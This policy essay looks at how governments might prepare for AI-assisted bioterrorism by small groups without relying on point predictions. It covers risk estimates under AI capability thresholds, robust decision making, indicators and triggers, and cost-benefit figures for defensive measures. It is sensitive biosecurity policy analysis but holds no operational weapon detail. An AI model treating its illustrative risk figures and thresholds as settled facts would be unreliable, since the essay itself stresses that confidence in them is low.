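> This assessment estimates the chance that, during 2028, a lone attacker or a group of at most five people deliberately starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The estimate depends on whether AI has crossed two thresholds by the start of 2028, which are a ten-point gain for science graduates in a demanding laboratory trial and a score of 7 out of 9 for the attack plans they write with AI. The chance is about 0.15% (90% interval 0.02% to 1.4%) if AI has not crossed both, and about 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) if it has. AI is roughly as likely as not to have crossed both by then, and giving the two central estimates equal weight produces about 0.6%. These estimates assume that AI companies and DNA suppliers neither remove nor add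 safeguards, and they exclude states, larger groups, accidents, and chemical, nuclear and radiological attacks. Confidence in the level of risk is low, because no such attack has happened and nobody has measured how many people would attempt one. Confidence that crossing the thresholds would raise the risk is moderate, because that conclusion holds across a wide range of attempt rates. Experts disagree widely. When researchers asked 77 forecasters a similar question about 2028, a quarter gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more. Proof that AI had crossed both thresholds would make 1.0% the central estimate. Evidence that people without biology doctorates attempt such attacks much more rarely, at about one per billion people a year, would lower the two estimates to about 0.12% and 0.28%. A law that made every DNA supplier screen its orders would lower both, by an amount that depends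 on how suppliers perform in tests. Analysts should revise the assessment after any of these developments, or if a much more capable open-weight model appears.

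## Why projections are made for preparation and not prediction

Righetti's model offers a government two figures for the annual risk, 0.15% if AI has not crossed his two thresholds and 1.0% if it has. Neither tells the government whether an attack will happen. The argument for preparing on the basis of such projections has five premises:

1. Attacks that could kill many thousands of people are rare.
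2. The inputs to any forecast of them are deeply uncertain.
3. What governments and companies do changes the outcome.
4. Preparation takes years.
5. Some measures are worth their cost in most plausible futures.

If all five are true, a government that waits for a reliable prediction will probably wait too long. It would do better to ask which measures help under many different projections.

### How well the premises hold

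Rare events can be predicted when their causes are well understood. A total solar eclipse crosses a given town only about once in four centuries on average, yet astronomers can time it to the second because they understand the mechanism. Nobody understands the causes of large WMD attacks, which are also rare, nearly as well. Crude chemical attacks by armed groups are much more common, so the premise of rarity does not apply to them.

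The pace of AI is a good example of deep uncertainty. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, imagine an analyst ten years earlier who extrapolates progress in predicting protein shapes. Accuracy on the hardest proteins in a regular competition rose from about 14% in 1994 to 32% in 2016. At that rate, researchers would have matched the AI system AlphaFold's accuracy in the 2070s, but AlphaFold reached it in 2020. The example is a little unfair to forecasters because it comes from a list of AI's successes, which leaves out fields where progress disappointed. The uncertainty is also smaller for nuclear weapons, because the need for fissile material is settled physics.

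Unlike a weather forecast, a WMD forecast can change the outcome it predicts, because a government that reads a forecast of an epidemic may prevent it. Suppose a government will fund DNA screening only if forecasters put the annual risk above 0.8%, and screening would cut that risk from 1.0% to 0.64%. If they publish 1.0%, the government funds screening and the risk falls to 0.64%. If they publish 0.64%, it does nothing and the risk stays at 1.0%. Any single figure would be wrong, but forecasters can correctly project a risk of 1.0% without screening and 0.64% with it.

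Forecasts can be self-defeating in this way only if someone can act on them to change the outcome. One government can decide how much vaccine to stockpile, but it has much less influence over how fast AI advances worldwide. Forecasts of AI progress are therefore less likely to be self-defeating than forecasts of epidemic deaths, and are closer in this respect to weather forecasts, which don't affect the weather.

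Long lead times are easy to document for nuclear forces. The United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, and Generous and colleagues write that even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that regulation also takes years to prepare, because governments must hire scarce experts, set up secure testing and write flexible legal powers, so a government that starts only when the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late. The premise that preparation takes years is weaker for goods that factories already make, such as respirators.

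Whether a measure is worthwhile in most futures depends on its cost and how well it works. Measures that are useful whatever AI turns out to do are among the likely candidates. CFG, a European think tank, looked for such policies, and one of its most urgent recommendations is that governments hire AI experts at close to industry pay. These experts could help with all four kinds of weapon.

### Danzig's ten propositions

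Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, argued in *Driving in the Dark* (2011) that defence planners should expect their long-term predictions to fail. The first five of his ten propositions explain the problem: people are inclined to predict, they always want more prediction than they can get, the Pentagon is especially prone to this, long-term security threats will still be unpredictable, and planning for several scenarios is good practice but won't prevent failure.

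Security is hard to predict partly because it involves opponents, who have a reason to change or hide their plans if the other side can predict them. When something will happen is also harder to predict than what will happen. Europeans had discussed a great war for decades before 1914, but bond prices did not fall significantly in the weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, so even investors with money at stake did not see how close the war was. Forecasters who agree that AI will eventually help novices make weapons have the same difficulty predicting when.

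The other five propositions say what to do about it. The right-hand column applies them to WMD.

| Danzig's advice | Possible use against WMD |
|---|---|
| Decide faster, but delay some decisions | Build a vaccine plant now and choose the vaccine once an outbreak begins |
| Make production more agile | Design the plant to switch quickly between products |
| Prefer adaptable equipment | Buy respirators and air filters, which work against many pathogens |
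| Build more for the short term | Replace sensors every few years, as attackers' options change |
| Encourage diversity and competition | Fund several detection methods, expecting some to fail |

Danzig's example is detecting biological attacks. American systems sampled the air for a short list of known pathogens, although attackers would increasingly be able to modify a pathogen or create a new one. Danzig proposed testing the blood of police officers and firefighters for signs of infection as they came off shift. An attacker can choose among many pathogens but has to make people ill, so a test for illness can work without predicting which pathogen the attacker will choose. Sequencing sewage to look for any unexpected virus also avoids the need for that prediction.

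The historical evidence is less systematic than the argument. Danzig warns readers not to admire Churchill's good predictions while ignoring his bad ones. But Danzig lists half a dozen American failures of prediction, such as not foreseeing the break-up of the Soviet Union, without counting the long-range predictions that came true. Danzig also cites Philip Tetlock's study of 284 experts and more than 27,000 questions, which is stronger evidence because it includes successes as well as failures.

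Danzig accepts that adaptable equipment is worse than specialised equipment when planners can predict how they will use it. Defence against chemical weapons requires some specialisation, because an antidote often works against only one class of chemical and has to be nearby before the attack. Planners therefore still have to guess which chemicals attackers are most likely to use.

### Robust decision making

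Robust decision making is a method for finding plans that do acceptably well in many possible futures. Researchers at RAND developed it as an alternative to "predict-then-act" analysis, which makes a best estimate of the future and picks the best plan for it. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, argue that under deep uncertainty predict-then-act leads either to gridlock, as people dispute the estimate, or to overconfidence in a plan that fails when the estimate is wrong. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, adds that searching for predictions can be "counterproductive and sometimes dangerous".

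The analysis starts from a plan instead of a prediction. Decision-makers first agree on their goals, the available plans and the uncertainties. Analysts then run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, with a different set of assumptions each time, and look for the sets of assumptions under which a plan fails. The decision-makers change the plan to deal with those weaknesses, or decide that doing so would cost too much, and repeat the process until they are satisfied.

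RAND used the method in 2007, when Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Nobody knew how likely a very large attack was. The model had 17 uncertain inputs, but only two largely determined whether the guarantee would save taxpayers money. One was the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and the other was the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would choose to cover. In the model, the guarantee saved money across a wide range of values for both.

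The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury concluded that the guarantee would cost money because they assumed that Congress would pay the uninsured nothing after a large attack. Under almost any other assumption about those payments, the guarantee would save money. Members of Congress could see that the result depended on this assumption without agreeing on the probability of an attack, and they renewed the guarantee.

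RAND's work for a Californian water agency shows the value of adjusting a plan as conditions change. The agency's 25-year plan became too expensive in about 120 of 200 simulated futures. RAND then tested a version that kept the same early investments but had the agency compare supply with demand every five years and act if the gap passed a preset size. It was too expensive in about 30 futures. With some extra early investment, the number fell to 25.

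However, this count does not show how likely the plan is to fail. A plan that fails in 25 of 200 futures could be very safe or very dangerous, depending on how likely those 25 are. Treating 25 as a small number assumes that the futures are about equally likely. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) examine whether it is rational to choose an option because it does well enough across many futures, and discuss two challenges to that rule. Analysts also have to decide which futures to include, and no model can test a plan against a route to a WMD attack that its designers left out.

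### What a 10% cut in risk is worth

Righetti's figures can show which decisions depend on the forecast. He values the 12,000 additional deaths a year from crossing both thresholds at about $100 billion, or roughly $8.3 million per death. The table uses that value to show what a measure would save each year if it cut the risk by 10%. The low and high columns show the ends of his 90% intervals.

| | Low | Median | High |
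|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per year, thresholds crossed | 1,200 | 14,000 | 305,000 |
| Yearly saving | $1 billion | $12 billion | $250 billion |
| Deaths per year, thresholds not crossed | 146 | 2,000 | 35,000 |
| Yearly saving | $0.1 billion | $1.7 billion | $29 billion |

If AI has crossed the thresholds, a measure that costs $0.5 billion a year pays for itself throughout the interval, so two people whose estimates of deaths differ 250-fold should still both buy it. If AI has not crossed them, the measure pays for itself only if expected deaths exceed 600 a year. The chance of that is about three in four, assuming the simulated results are roughly lognormal. The government could lose at most the $0.5 billion a year it spends, which is small compared with the possible saving.

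The conclusion also depends on the assumption that the measure cuts the risk by 10%. At the low end of the risk estimates with the thresholds crossed, it has to cut the risk by at least 5% to cover its cost, and few defences have been tested well enough to show that they would. The estimated savings are probably too low, though, because they leave out illness and economic damage.

A measure that costs $20 billion a year breaks even at 24,000 deaths a year, which is above Righetti's median of 14,000 but below the average of about 58,000 that his intervals imply. The measure is therefore worth buying only if the decision is based on the average rather than the median.

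Whether buying the measures is the robust choice also depends on how robustness is defined. If the thresholds are crossed, there is only about a 37% chance that deaths exceed 24,000, so a government that wants the measures to be worth their cost in most futures would decline them. A government that wants to minimise its worst regret would buy them, because within the interval it would waste at most $19 billion a year by buying but could forgo $230 billion by declining. The second rule relies entirely on the top of the interval, where the evidence is weakest.

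The government may be able to spend a small part of the money now on designs, contracts and trained staff, and the rest only if the danger grows. This works only if it knows what to watch for and how quickly it could act.

### Indicators and triggers

A trigger is a value of an indicator at which someone has agreed in advance to take a stated action. The water agency's preset gap between supply and demand is an example. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a public registry where AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file such "if-then" plans, including the resources they would commit. Before a crisis, each could then see what the others intended to do. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) also recommends regular drills to test whether the plans work.

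The table gives one example for each of the four sources of uncertainty. The values are illustrative.

| Source | Indicator | Trigger | Agreed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI capabilities | Laboratory trials with each new generation of models | AI adds five percentage points to science graduates' success rate | Developers restrict access, and governments start the slowest purchases |
| Governance | Test orders that inspectors send to DNA suppliers | Suppliers fill more than 10% of the orders they should stop | Regulators suspend the suppliers that failed |
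| Conversion into attacks | Confirmed attempts by people without biology doctorates | Two in one year | Police reassign staff, and forecasters raise the attempt rate |
| Defences | Time from alert to first vaccine doses in a yearly exercise | More than 100 days | Government pays for standby manufacturing |

The trigger for AI capabilities is a rise of five percentage points, half of Righetti's threshold, because a defence that takes four years to build will arrive late if work starts only when AI crosses the threshold. Detecting this smaller rise requires larger trials. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 6%, researchers would need about 210 people in each group, compared with about 90 for a rise from 1% to 11%. Active Site's trial had 77 people in its larger group.

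Other weapons require different indicators. For nuclear and radiological weapons, an unexplained loss of material is more informative than any test of an AI model. To track the risk that AI worsens a nuclear crisis, governments could watch whether states give AI a larger role in early warning or launch decisions.

Some alarms will be false. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a danger is real, and an indicator passes its trigger 90% of the time if the danger is real and 10% of the time if it is not. Half of the indicator's alarms will then be false. If a second, independent indicator of the same quality also passes its trigger, the chance that the danger is real rises to 90%. It therefore makes sense to take minor, reversible actions when one indicator passes its trigger, and to require two for major actions. Mengesha warns that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax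 standards, while missed alarms let harm build up unnoticed.

An indicator is of little use if nobody has committed to act on it. Roadside bombs caused 50% to 80% of American deaths in Iraq between the summer of 2005 and the spring of 2008, and all the main types had appeared by 2005. Yet the Pentagon took more than two years to act on a request for vehicles that could withstand them. Danzig cites a study that attributes the delay mainly to resistance inside the armed services, whose leaders hoped such wars would be short. Mengesha suggests that companies put up bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when a trigger was met.

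Agreeing on a trigger can also help when nobody knows where the real danger begins. In experiments based on climate negotiations, players had to invest together to avoid a catastrophe. They largely stopped investing when they were unsure where the threshold lay, even though they preferred to cooperate. An agreed trigger gives everyone the same point at which to act, even if that point is somewhat arbitrary.

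### Setting priorities without probabilities

Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) repeats a saying among futurists that "every policy is a prediction", and this is true of preparation. A government that buys respirators instead of radiation detectors has implicitly judged that respirators will prevent more harm for the money. It cannot work out which to buy first from projections that lack probabilities.

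*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes a 2025 workshop hosted by a Canadian think tank and the Canadian government, where about 30 participants discussed five futures, from a stall in AI progress to an AI system that nobody controls. The organisers asked them to set likelihood aside and consider what would follow if each future occurred. This is a good way to find gaps in policy. But the recommendations ranged from strengthening cyber defences to preventing the development of superintelligence, and a government that cannot act on all of them needs some idea of how likely each future is.

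*A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2021) proposes combining the two approaches by writing plausible scenarios and then estimating how likely each one is. The probabilities can be rough. For the $0.5 billion measure, it is enough to know that expected deaths probably exceed 600 a year.

Winter and Bullock accept that some anticipation is necessary, but argue that governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money" on keeping their options open. They reason that the stakes would justify even a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing. Righetti's figures don't support spending on that scale for WMD. If AI has crossed the thresholds, a measure with a 5% chance of cutting the risk by 10% is worth about $0.6 billion a year at the median. Winter and Bullock are considering higher stakes, a change as large as the Industrial Revolution. Still, their argument would justify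 every promising programme at once, so it can't be used to choose between them.

Righetti concludes, more moderately, that the risk calls for "action, but not overreaction". He points out that even a risk of tens of thousands of expected deaths a year has to be weighed against other public health priorities, such as preventing natural pandemics.

### Vivid scenarios

In February 2025 NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, asked senior leaders to respond to a fictional pandemic that extremists had engineered with AI's help and that killed 60 million people. An extreme case like this is a good test of whether hospitals and governments can cope, but it is a poor basis for a budget. Its death toll is 24 times the average for an epidemic in Righetti's model, so a planner who treated it as typical would overestimate the benefit of preparing by a similar factor.

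Placing a scenario next to a statistic can also mislead. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a biological scenario as plausible but not likely, then reports a survey in which 272 researchers gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 from AI-enabled weapons and other means of mass harm. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, so an economic disaster that killed nobody could count. A reader could easily mistake the 12% for the probability of the biological scenario, which is only one of many events the figure covers.

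*The rise of the futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020) discusses planners who ask only what an event would do, not how likely it is. This avoids some errors in judging probability, but planners can still fixate on one memorable story. The paper advises against exotic or emotionally charged scenarios and recommends drawing on experts and existing threats. Using many scenarios, as RAND does, also helps, because people don't get attached to any one of many simulated futures.

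### Claims that nothing can refute

A forecaster can avoid ever being wrong by saying "this is not a prediction". In 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a US Senate committee that AI systems could enable large-scale biological attacks by 2025 or 2026. No such attack has happened, but this does not contradict a claim about what AI *could* enable. Wasil and colleagues, who cite the testimony, say that scenario analysis is about plausibility, not certainty, and that plausible threats are worth taking seriously, but almost any threat can meet that standard.

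Researchers can still test parts of a projection, for example with laboratory trials or test orders to DNA suppliers. A forecaster who wants others to take a projection seriously should say in advance which results would count against it and set a date to review it. If an assumption fails, the forecaster should revise or withdraw the projection, even though no attack has proved it wrong.

### When preparation does harm

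Preparation can create dangers as well as cost money. Work on biological defences trains people in skills that attackers would need, and the FBI blamed the 2001 letter attacks on a government researcher. In Righetti's model, people with biology PhDs account for about 0.12 percentage points of today's 0.15% annual risk. If a defence programme increased their number by a tenth, and the newcomers were as likely as the others to attack, the risk would rise by about 0.012 points, cancelling about 80% of the benefit of a measure that cut the total by 10%. Vetting staff could reduce this problem, and buying respirators avoids it.

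Publishing a plan can also spread dangerous knowledge. Righetti leaves out details of which viruses might cause an epidemic and offers to share more with some decision-makers on request. The omission makes part of his estimate harder to check, but readers can still use the numbers without those details. Public alarm carries a risk too, as al-Qaeda's interest in biological weapons showed.

### When prediction is worth attempting

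Prediction has the best record on questions that resolve soon. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Its questions generally concerned events between a month and a year away, and the organisers chose ones with reasonable answers between 10% and 90%. The best forecasters' skill there is a reason to trust predictions about whether Congress will pass a screening law next year or when a vaccine will enter trials, but a much weaker reason to trust an estimate of a 0.15% annual risk.

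A better prediction is also worth paying for when it could change a decision. If AI has crossed the thresholds, no estimate within Righetti's interval would change the case for the $0.5 billion measure, so further research on the death toll would not help with that decision. The decision on the $20 billion measure depends on whether expected deaths are above or below 24,000 a year, and finding out could save the government billions.

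Prediction matters most for decisions that cannot be reversed. A water agency can correct its plan after five years, but a developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model after releasing it. Monitoring and triggers for changing course come too late, so the developer has to judge before release what people will be able to do with the model, including with tools that do not exist yet.
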